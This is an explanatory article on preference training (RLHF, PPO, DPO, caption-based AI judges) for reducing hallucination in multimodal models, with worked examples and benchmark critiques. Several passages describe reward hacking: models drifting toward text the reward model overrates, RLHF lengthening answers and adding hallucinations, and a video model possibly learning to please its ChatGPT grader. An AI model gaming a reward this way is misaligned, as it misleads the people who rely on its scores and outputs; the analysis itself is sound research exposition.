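# Language models as judges of factuality for reducing hallucination in image and video models

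## Hallucination in image and video models, and how preference training works

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video frames as input alongside text. People use them to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Research papers also call these models large multimodal models (LMMs), multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or vision-language models (VLMs). Their best-known fault is hallucination, which is content in a response that the image or video does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had human annotators check answers from GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them.

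Preference training is one way to reduce hallucination. It compares two answers to the same question and trains the model to favour answers like the one that fits the picture better. People can make these comparisons, but this costs money. Much of the work since 2023 instead uses another AI model, called the judge.

### How a picture reaches a language model

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three-part design of these models. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, each a list of numbers summarising one patch of the picture. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the vectors for the picture and the user's question as one sequence, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at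 a time. Each new token depends on the picture, the question and everything the model has written so far.

LLaVA, an open model that many experiments in this field start from, has a simple design. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trains a version in which the encoder is a network called CLIP, the connector is a single linear layer, and the language model is Vicuna, an open text chatbot. The smaller of the paper's two models takes images of 256 by 256 pixels. Small print and distant faces may be lost at that resolution, and *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists information loss in the encoder among the suspected causes of hallucination.

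Video models mostly reuse this design and treat a clip as a series of still images. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) builds on a model that encodes video frames with LanguageBind and passes the output through a two-layer connector to Vicuna. Sampling the frames discards information before any encoder runs. To caption 900,000 videos, the team gave GPT-4V ten evenly spaced frames from each. Ten frames from a one-minute clip are about six seconds apart, so a two-second action can fall between them and be missing from the input.

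### Types of hallucination

In an invented photograph, a woman sits on a park bench, a brown dog lies on the ground at her feet, and nobody else is in view. A model could make four kinds of error about it.

- Object: "A bicycle leans against the bench." There is no bicycle.
- Attribute: "The dog is white." The dog exists, but the colour is wrong.
- Relation: "The dog is lying on the bench." Both things exist, but not in that arrangement.
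- Event: "A boy throws a ball and the dog runs after it." The boy, the ball and the chase are all made up.

The fourth type, event hallucination, comes from *Hal-Eval* (2024), which defines it as a non-existent target with an episode invented around it, including attributes, relations and actions. Other papers classify errors differently. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) puts events and miscounted objects under attributes and treats relative position as a relation, while *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts spatial errors under attributes. Figures for "relation hallucination" in different papers may therefore count different mistakes.

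Video adds errors about time. If a man in a clip pours milk and then stirs it, a response that says he stirs first identifies every object correctly but gets the order wrong. *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (2024) describes VideoHallucer, a test for video models that has a separate category for temporal errors.

For *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues had people correct the hallucinated parts of responses to about 1,400 prompts. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0% and actions 5.3%, and the rest were miscellaneous. A measure that checks only for non-existent objects would miss more than half of these errors. In *Hal-Eval*, which used GPT-4 to sort the errors in model-written descriptions, the share of event hallucinations rose markedly as descriptions grew longer.

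Models usually invent common objects that fit the scene. Li and colleagues compared the objects that four models hallucinated with the object counts in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs used to build much of the models' training data. About half of the hallucinated objects in each image belonged to COCO's ten most common categories. The models also tended to hallucinate objects that often appear with something in the image, such as a mouse or keyboard with a laptop.

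### Why imitation can teach guessing

After the vision encoder and the language model have learned to work together on captioned images, developers fine-tune the combined model on example conversations. This stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives an image, a question and an example answer, and training raises the probability of each token of that answer. In symbols, SFT minimises

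$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the image and question, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns.

This formula is the same whether or not the model could have got the answer from the picture. Suppose an annotator looks at a full-size photograph and writes that a shop sign reads "Open until nine", but the model receives the photograph at 256 pixels, where the sign is illegible. Training still raises the probability of those words. Because the vectors from the encoder don't contain them, the model can lower its loss only by learning to produce likely sign text whenever it receives an illegible sign. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that the people and programs that write example answers have no access to what the model perceives, so training the model to imitate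 those answers teaches it to guess.

For *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions from GPT-4V, a much stronger model. Their model then mentioned far more objects, but the share of its responses with at least one hallucination, as counted by humans, rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The GPT-4V descriptions were better than the smaller model could write, but training on them made it less reliable because it learned to supply a level of detail that it could not perceive.

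Some example answers are also false. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's original 150,000 training dialogues from captions and object locations, without access to the images, and some details it invented survived the filtering. Li and colleagues suspect that such synthetic data explains why LLaVA put non-existent objects into 32.7% of its short captions, compared with 3.7% for InstructBLIP, a model whose training data came from existing public datasets. But the difference in caption length weakens this comparison. LLaVA's captions averaged 64 words and InstructBLIP's fewer than nine, which left InstructBLIP less room for mistakes.

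SFT also only gives the model answers to copy. When the model writes on its own that the dog is white, no step of the training marks that sentence as wrong. Sun and colleagues tried to get around this by discarding the worst 30%, 50% or 70% of the LLaVA data and fine-tuning on the rest, but hallucination scores barely changed. They attribute this to the lack of negative feedback, but acknowledge that their filtering model may have been too weak to identify the bad examples, so the test is inconclusive.

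Imitating short, correct answers about visible things still helps. LLaVA's score on POPE, a test of yes/no questions about objects, rose from 76.0 to 82.7 when the same team added human-annotated question-and-answer data to its fine-tuning. But this training gives the model no signal about the mistakes it makes in its own long answers.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair supplies that signal. It consists of two responses to the same input, one marked preferred and the other rejected. For the park photograph, the preferred response might mention a brown dog and the rejected one a white dog. Developers usually sample both responses from the model they want to improve, so the rejected one contains an error the model actually makes.

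The classic way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Sun and colleagues' system, LLaVA-RLHF, uses a copy of the fine-tuned multimodal model as its reward model, but replaces the last step, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that outputs one number for the whole response.

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model's training loss follows directly:

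$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the input (picture and question), $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. If the two scores are equal, the implied probability of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.693. If $y_w$ scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.127.

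The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score for a given input would not change it. A high reward therefore predicts that the labeller would choose this response over lower-scoring ones, for whatever reason, but doesn't guarantee that the response is free of hallucination.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

With a reward model in hand, developers can let the multimodal model write its own responses and adjust it so that the scores go up. Pure score-chasing works badly. The reward model learned from responses that resemble the starting model's, and its scores mean little for text that looks very different. A model under enough pressure will drift to such text and collect high scores for it, which is a form of reward hacking: raising the reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The usual objective therefore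 subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The model under training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of training, usually straight after SFT. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the current model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start loses $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.46 points of reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for the penalty: it keeps the model's answers varied,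 when they might otherwise collapse into a single high-scoring one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm for this objective. It samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score better than expected. A separate network, the value model, predicts the expected score. PPO also caps how much any one update can gain by moving the model further. It needs a lot of memory because it uses several models at once. Sun and colleagues had to fit four on each graphics processor (the model being trained, its frozen original, the reward model and the value model), which they did by training only small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

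*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same input and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Each response's training signal is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026).

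### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model as well, and most of the hallucination work with AI judges relies on it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

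The ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies up the responses with high reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do in practice. The trick is to solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

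The Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input. $Z(x)$ is identical for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

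As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, $x$ is the input, including the image or video, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is held close to the frozen copy, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. Each fraction is a response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and the natural logarithm of that fraction is the response's log-ratio.

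Before training, the two models are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on any pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If, for example, training raises the log-ratio of the preferred response to +2 and lowers that of the rejected one to −3, the preferred response becomes about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for video and *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used for images, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = -\log 0.622$, or about 0.474.

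These shifts apply to entire responses. Spread over a 60-token answer, a log-ratio of +2 makes each token only about 3% more likely on average.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the update for each pair is multiplied by a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so the model updates more on pairs it orders badly. In the example, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.378, whereas a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −0.5, gets a weight of 0.622. They also found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

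Two properties of the loss matter for hallucination. First, it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 give the same 0.474 as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the preferred response has become less likely than it was before training. Second, nothing in the loss tests whether the label is correct, so if a judge prefers the answer with the white dog, training makes white dogs more likely. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters. These were all text tasks, so the results don't show whether DPO reduces errors about pictures, which depends heavily on who labels the pairs.

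### How researchers measure hallucination

Five benchmarks recur in this literature, and they differ in what does the grading.

POPE, by Li and colleagues, tests models with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about absent objects, and a simple program checks each answer against object labels. Depending on the version of the test, the absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with those in the picture. One early model, mPLUG-Owl, answered yes 96% of the time on the random version and so scored 53% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. POPE remains in use, including in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

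AMBER tests how accurately models describe the existence, attributes and relations of objects in 1,004 images. It grades answers against human annotations using fixed rules, without a language model. In one part, the model describes images freely, and AMBER counts the objects it mentions that are not there. In the other, the model answers yes/no questions, which are scored by accuracy over all questions and by F1 (a combination of precision and recall) over those whose true answer is "no". *RLAIF-V* reports AMBER results only from the yes/no part.

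Object HalBench tests models on detailed descriptions of COCO photographs. The version that Yu and colleagues set up for *RLHF-V* uses 300 images and eight differently worded prompts. In this version, ChatGPT extracts the objects mentioned in each description, and an object counts as false if COCO's human-made labels don't list it for that image. The response-level rate is the share of descriptions with at least one false object, counting only descriptions that mention a COCO object. The mention-level rate is the share of all object mentions that are false. If a model writes two descriptions that mention ten objects each, and one of those 20 mentions is false, its response-level rate is 50% and its mention-level rate is 5%.

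MMHal-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions, chosen because an early LLaVA model hallucinated on them. GPT-4 grades each answer without access to the image, by comparing it with a list of object names and a human-written answer. Yu and colleagues judged this reference information too incomplete for GPT-4 to catch hallucinations reliably, so they had people determine the hallucination rate for *RLHF-V*. *RLAIF-V* uses GPT-4 again, so the two papers' MMHal-Bench rates come from different graders.

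MHumanEval, also from *RLHF-V*, uses only human graders. It combines 50 samples from Object HalBench with the 96 from MMHal-Bench. Annotators mark the hallucinated passages in each response and classify them as objects, positions, numbers or others. The main metric is the share of responses with any hallucination. *RLAIF-V* kept the human grading but labelled only whole responses, to save money.

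## Human preference labels and a reward model that reads captions

Before AI judges became common, people supplied the preference labels. In 2023, Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on such labels and used it to train LLaVA-RLHF, a now long-outdated model that they describe as the first multimodal model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model often missed the errors it was meant to penalise, so the team gave it written descriptions of the picture, which caption-based judges also rely on.

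### Collecting the comparisons

Sun and colleagues started from 10,000 LLaVA conversations held out of fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned model regenerated the last reply in each conversation several times, with enough randomness that the replies differed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared two replies for each conversation. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000.

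The workers first chose the response with fewer hallucinations, which the instructions defined as claims that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports. If they judged the responses equal on this, they chose the more helpful or less incorrect one.

However, each training pair records only which response won. A single reward model learned from all the pairs, so it could not distinguish a win on accuracy from a win on helpfulness. The team considered training a separate reward model for honesty but left that for later work.

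One of the worked examples for the workers, a picture of a cat on a couch, also contains a mistake. Response 1 describes the cat's paws as tucked under its chest. According to the explanation, this is a hallucination because the paws are in front of the chest, and Response 2 is factual. But the label marks Response 1 as having fewer hallucinations. This may be a typing error in the paper, but a worker who followed the label would have learned to prefer the response with the hallucination.

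### Why the reward model missed errors

The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned multimodal model, so it had much the same limits. If the vision encoder loses the detail that a dog is brown, the model may write "white", and a reward model with a similar encoder has no visual evidence that this is wrong. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations.

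PPO still raised the scores, but through reward hacking. The team observed that RLHF often made responses longer, and that longer responses tended to contain more hallucinations. They think this is why plain RLHF improved general answer quality but not performance on MMHal-Bench, their hallucination test.

A common remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the changed model's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Sun and colleagues rejected this because it was too expensive and might not make the reward model much better at distinguishing true responses from false ones.

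### Adding captions and penalties

Their alternative, Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), gives the reward model text that people have already written about the picture. The two versions differ in one part of the input:

- In plain RLHF, the reward model receives the image, the user's question and the response, and outputs a score.
- In Fact-RLHF, it receives the image, a block of factual information, the user's question and the response, and outputs a score.

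For photographs from COCO, the factual block contains five human-written captions. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it contains three rationales, which are short explanations of the right answer. The team trained this reward model on the same 10,000 comparisons and supplied the factual block during both this training and PPO. The model that writes the responses never receives the block, so users only need to give the finished model an image and a question.

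Suppose a caption for the park photograph reads "A woman on a bench with a brown dog at her feet". If a response calls the dog white, the reward model can find the contradiction by comparing the two texts, even if the encoder has lost the colour. But if the response mentions a bicycle and no caption does, the captions may not show whether there is no bicycle or the caption writers left it out. Captions therefore help most with things people usually describe.

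Fact-RLHF also adjusts the score by fixed rules. Of the 72,000 prompts used for PPO, 22,000 were yes/no or multiple-choice questions with known answers. A correct response to one of these gains 2 points and a wrong one gains nothing. The paper calls this rule a correctness penalty, although it works as a bonus. An incomplete response to any prompt loses 8 points.

For LLaVA prompts, a further rule divides the response's length in tokens by the maximum of 896 and multiplies the result by a coefficient of −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. An extra 100 tokens therefore lowers the reward by about 1.1 points for a general question and 4.5 points for a detailed description, but raises it by 0.3 points for a reasoning question.

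### What the ablation shows

An ablation changes or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The table shows the results for the 7B model (7 billion parameters) after training on the team's full fine-tuning data. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality by having GPT-4 rate each response relative to one from a text-only GPT-4, whose level is set to 100.

| Training | Reward model | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) |
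|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 |

Replacing the 7B reward model with a 13B one raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points but left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged. Only Fact-RLHF improved the MMHal-Bench score. The captions may not account for all of that improvement, because Fact-RLHF also includes the correctness rule and the ablation did not test captions alone.

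The improvement is also small for a test of 96 questions. The paper gives no margin of error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.7, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 6, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.25, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two models question by question would be more precise, but the paper gives only averages.

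Sun and colleagues' more detailed results raise a further doubt. GPT-4 rates a response from 0 to 2 if it contains a hallucination and from 3 to 6 if it doesn't, with more informative responses rated higher within each range. In the team's own check, its verdicts on whether a response contained a hallucination matched human ones in 94% of cases. Between SFT and Fact-RLHF, the 7B model's average rating rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but the share of its responses with a hallucination went from 67% to 68%. For the 13B model, the average rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share from 55% to 57%. The ratings improved because responses became more informative, while hallucinated responses remained about as common. Neither measure counts the false claims within a response, so both could miss a drop in their number.

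The gain was also uneven across question types. Twelve questions about comparing objects accounted for over 40% of the 7B model's net improvement, while its average score on questions about absent objects fell from 2.08 to 1.83.

Another weakness of the scale is that a model that answered every question with a true but useless sentence would average 3, well above LLaVA-RLHF's score. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive responses can score well and recommend running LLaVA-Bench alongside MMHal-Bench.

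By contrast, the 7B model's POPE score fell even though the model wrongly confirmed fewer absent objects after Fact-RLHF. The score is F1, which combines the share of real objects the model confirms with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. After Fact-RLHF, the model said yes to 41.8% of the questions, down from 47.1% after SFT. Half the questions concern absent objects, so the reported accuracy and share of yes answers determine the error rates. On the version with commonly co-occurring objects, the model wrongly confirmed about 13% of absent objects, down from 19%, but missed about 25% of real objects, up from 20%. Fact-RLHF thus made the model more cautious on yes/no questions, but the MMHal-Bench results don't show the same caution in open-ended answers.

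### Correcting an answer instead of ranking it

Yu and colleagues collected human feedback differently for RLHF-V, by having annotators correct responses. They then paired each corrected response, labeled as preferred, with the original, labeled as rejected. The two differed only in the parts that the annotators had corrected.

Another example from LLaVA-RLHF shows why this can help. Two responses describe a crowded street. Response 1 mentions an Apple store and several vehicles that aren't in the picture, and Response 2 mentions a man with an umbrella who isn't there either. Response 2 is labeled as better because it has fewer errors, but training on this label may make the model more likely to invent details like the umbrella. The label also doesn't identify which words made Response 1 worse, so from this pair alone, a model could just as well learn to avoid counting pedestrians, which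 only Response 1 does.

If an annotator instead deletes the umbrella from Response 2, the two versions differ only in the error, so training has little else to learn from the pair. A correction can also supply a right answer that neither response contains. If both responses misread a clock, for example, the annotator can write down the right time instead of ranking two wrong ones.

Yu and colleagues describe the difference between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum:

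$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people want, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern that correlates with the preferred responses, such as more frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. Learning from $Y_s$ leads to reward hacking, and $Y_n$ increases the number of examples the model needs. A correction keeps most of the original wording, so it removes most of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$.

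They also changed DPO to give the corrected words more weight. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. Their version, dense DPO, scores a response as

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right].$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gives each token. The term $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ stops longer responses from scoring higher because of their length. The team set $\gamma$ to 5, so six corrected tokens in a 60-token response carry 36% of the total weight instead of 10%.

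### What the corrections achieved

Yu and colleagues trained Muffin, an open multimodal model, on corrections to about 1,400 of its own responses. On MHumanEval, the share of responses with an object hallucination fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative reduction of 34.8%, which is the paper's headline figure. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about 26%.

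The corrections explain only part of this improvement. The team also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions with human-written answers, and stopped cropping its training images, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 without the corrections lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, about half of the total reduction. But it left object hallucination at 34.3%, so the improvement on objects probably comes from the corrections.

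The extra weight on corrected words made little difference. With ordinary DPO, the overall hallucination rate was 57.5% instead of 55.5%, a difference of three responses out of 146.

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 human preferences from LLaVA-RLHF. About 200 corrections reduced the hallucination rate as much as all 2,200 rankings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the corrections dealt with Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings compared responses by a LLaVA model. When the team applied its data and method to LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only a relative 5.9%. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training a model on its own errors.

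### What human labels cost and how consistent they are

More recent work gives a better idea of what careful labels cost. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid an annotation company to correct 1,000 image captions by Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. The captions average over 200 words and describe screenshots, photographs, charts, film frames and posters. The company received 17 yuan for a caption with hallucinations and 12 yuan for an accurate one. The hallucination rates for the five kinds of image imply that 626 captions contained errors, so the total was about 15,000 yuan, or 15 yuan (roughly two US dollars) per caption. That is several times the price of a comparison in LLaVA-RLHF. The annotators located 1,724 errors. The set is for testing models rather than training them, but correcting long responses for training would probably cost a similar amount.

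The higher price for captions with errors was meant to encourage thorough checking, but it could also tempt annotators to mark doubtful details as wrong. As safeguards, annotators checked one another's work, and the team sent back any batch that fell below a 97% acceptance threshold. The acceptance rate measures how much of the work passed review, not how often two people working independently would mark the same words.

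Independent judgements of hallucination can differ a great deal. For *TASTE* (2026), a dataset about AI-generated graphic designs, evaluators marked each image as having no, minor or major hallucination. Their agreement on two sets of images, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.141 and 0.165, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On more than half the images, the only disagreement was between "no" and "minor". Individual evaluators chose "major" anywhere from 3% to 26% of the time. These figures are for generated images and don't apply directly to answers about photographs, but annotators who compare two flawed answers also have to decide whether a small inaccuracy counts as an error.

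*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest effort of this kind, with over 120,000 human-ranked pairs from about 30,000 questions on images, videos and safety. More than 50 annotators and eight experts worked on it for two months. They scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the picture and ethics, then ranked the responses and gave reasons. The 9,575 image questions that call for long answers took over eight minutes each on average, or nearly 1,300 hours in total.

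The annotators also turned ties into preference pairs. If all the responses to a question were poor, they wrote a correct answer to serve as the preferred one. If all were good, they added errors to create a rejected one. These added errors may not resemble the ones that models make. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.64 at locating errors that another model had inserted, but only 0.10 at locating real ones.

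Zhang and colleagues argue that human annotation is worth the expense because AI models still miss subtle differences between responses. They report that GPT-4o compared responses much less accurately than human experts. But they accept that human annotation is hard to scale, and propose that annotators work alongside a reward model trained on their data.

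## Text-only judges that read a caption instead of watching the video

Sun and colleagues' reward model received captions alongside the image, whereas a caption-based judge receives only text. Judging from text takes less compute, especially for video, where the judge would otherwise have to process many frames for every response. But the judge cannot check anything that the caption omits or gets wrong.

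LLaVA-Hound-DPO is an early video model trained this way. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind MM-RLHF, introduced it in a 2024 paper on direct preference optimization (DPO) for video. They describe it as the first successful use of DPO on a video model.

### From videos to preference pairs

The pipeline has five steps:

1. GPT-4V writes a detailed caption for each of 900,000 videos. It receives ten evenly spaced frames and the short caption that came with the video.
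2. ChatGPT, which receives only the detailed caption, writes three questions about the video and a reference answer to each.
3. The team fine-tunes an existing model, Video-LLaVA, on 240,000 of these questions and answers, together with image data. The fine-tuned model then writes six answers to each of 20,000 questions, with enough randomness that they differ.
4. ChatGPT scores the resulting 120,000 answers one at a time. It receives the caption, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, writes a brief explanation and gives a score from 1 to 5.
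5. For each question, the team pairs one answer that scored 3 or more with one that scored below 3. It drops questions whose six answers all fall on the same side of that line, which leaves about 17,000 pairs for DPO.

According to the paper's text, the choice within each group is random, but its diagram shows the highest-scoring answer paired with the lowest. The difference matters because a random choice can pair an answer scored 3 with one scored 2, and a slightly different verdict would have reversed their labels or removed the pair.

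The captions can be very detailed. For a video titled "When you flip a pancake", GPT-4V described a spatula shaped like a Stormtrooper helmet and transcribed a joke written on the cooked side of the pancake. A judge with this caption can check far more than a judge with only the title.

ChatGPT's instructions list relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness as criteria. They define accuracy mainly as agreement with the reference answer and never mention hallucination. A true answer that leaves out half of the reference answer can therefore score 2 and become the rejected response.

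The question, the reference answer and the judge's evidence all come from the same caption, so comparing them cannot reveal a mistake in it. In the first version of the paper, the 20,000 questions also come from the fine-tuning data, so the model had already learned to imitate the reference answers before ChatGPT compared the model's answers with them.

### A worked example

Suppose a 40-second clip shows a man making an omelette. He cracks three eggs into a bowl, picks out a piece of shell, beats the eggs with chopsticks and pours them into a black pan. GPT-4V receives ten frames, about four seconds apart, and misses the piece of shell because he removes it between two of them. It also mistakes the chopsticks for a fork. Its caption reads: "A man cracks three eggs into a bowl, beats them with a fork and pours them into a black pan."

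From this caption, ChatGPT writes the question "What does the man do after cracking the eggs?" and the reference answer "He beats them with a fork and pours them into a black pan." The video model's six answers might then receive these scores:

| Model's answer | Does it fit the video? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He beats them with a fork and pours them into a black pan. | No, wrong utensil | 5 |
| He beats the eggs and pours them into a pan. | Yes | 4 |
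| He beats them with chopsticks and pours them into a pan. | Yes | 3 |
| He picks out a piece of shell and then beats the eggs. | Yes, but incomplete | 2 |
| He beats the eggs and pours them into a cake tin. | No, wrong container | 2 |
| He puts the eggs in the fridge. | No | 1 |

Three answers can serve as the preferred response and three as the rejected one, which gives nine possible pairs. In four of them, the preferred answer is true and the rejected one is false. For example, training the model to prefer the answer with a score of 4 to the one about the fridge teaches it something true about the video. In another pair, the preferred answer is the one about the fork and the rejected answer is the one about the piece of shell, so training on it would make a false answer more likely and a true one less likely. In the other four pairs, both answers are true or both are false.

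### How ChatGPT's verdicts compare with GPT-4V's

To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues compared its scores with those of GPT-4V, which received the video frames. They sampled 200 videos from each of their three sources and took two answers per video, one that ChatGPT had preferred and one it had rejected. A content filter blocked some requests, leaving 490 videos with GPT-4V scores for both answers.

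ChatGPT's average score was 2.9 and GPT-4V's was 3.5. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.47, so either judge's scores account for only about 22% of the variance in the other's. About three quarters of ChatGPT's scores were within one point of GPT-4V's, and the rest differed by two or more.

Excluding ties, ChatGPT and GPT-4V preferred the same answer in over 70% of pairs. Across the three sources, they agreed on 286 of the 490 pairs (58%) and disagreed on 107 (22%), and the other 97 (20%) were ties. The ties must come from GPT-4V, since ChatGPT had already preferred one answer in every pair. If the same shares hold for the training set, GPT-4V would reverse ChatGPT's choice in about 3,700 of the 17,000 pairs.

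The test used only pairs of answers that ChatGPT had already rated differently, so it doesn't show how well the judges agree on two answers of similar quality. The training set also contains only such pairs, so the test does match the intended use.

A more serious limitation is that the text-only judge was compared with GPT-4V rather than with people, and GPT-4V also wrote the captions. If GPT-4V mistakes chopsticks for a fork both when captioning and when judging, the two judges can agree on the same mistake, and the test counts that as a success.

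The two judges' inputs also differed. ChatGPT received a reference answer, but GPT-4V's listed inputs don't include one, even though its instructions call for comparing the answer with the "ground truth answer". This difference may explain some of the disagreement, and perhaps some of GPT-4V's generous scoring.

The version Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 at NAACL, a language-technology conference, adds a human check of the captions but still has none for ChatGPT's scores or preferences.

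### Accuracy after training

DPO on the 17,000 pairs raised the model's average accuracy on three sets of video questions from 62.65% to 70.75%. Accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points on MSVD-QA, 11.4 on MSRVTT-QA and 7.9 on TGIF-QA. The NAACL version adds a fourth set, Next-QA, on which accuracy rose from 60.60% to 74.27%.

These tests measure whether an answer matches a short reference answer, not how many of its claims are false. One MSRVTT-QA question asks what a cartoon is about, and the reference answer is "superhero". Before DPO, the model described a character in a spacesuit and invented a speech bubble. After DPO, it answered that the show seemed to be about adventure and exploration. The new answer leaves out the invented speech bubble but is much vaguer.

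ChatGPT also graded these tests, so the model may have learned to write answers that ChatGPT scores highly, as well as answers that fit the video better. An independent grader or human ratings could separate the two effects, but the paper has neither for its trained model.

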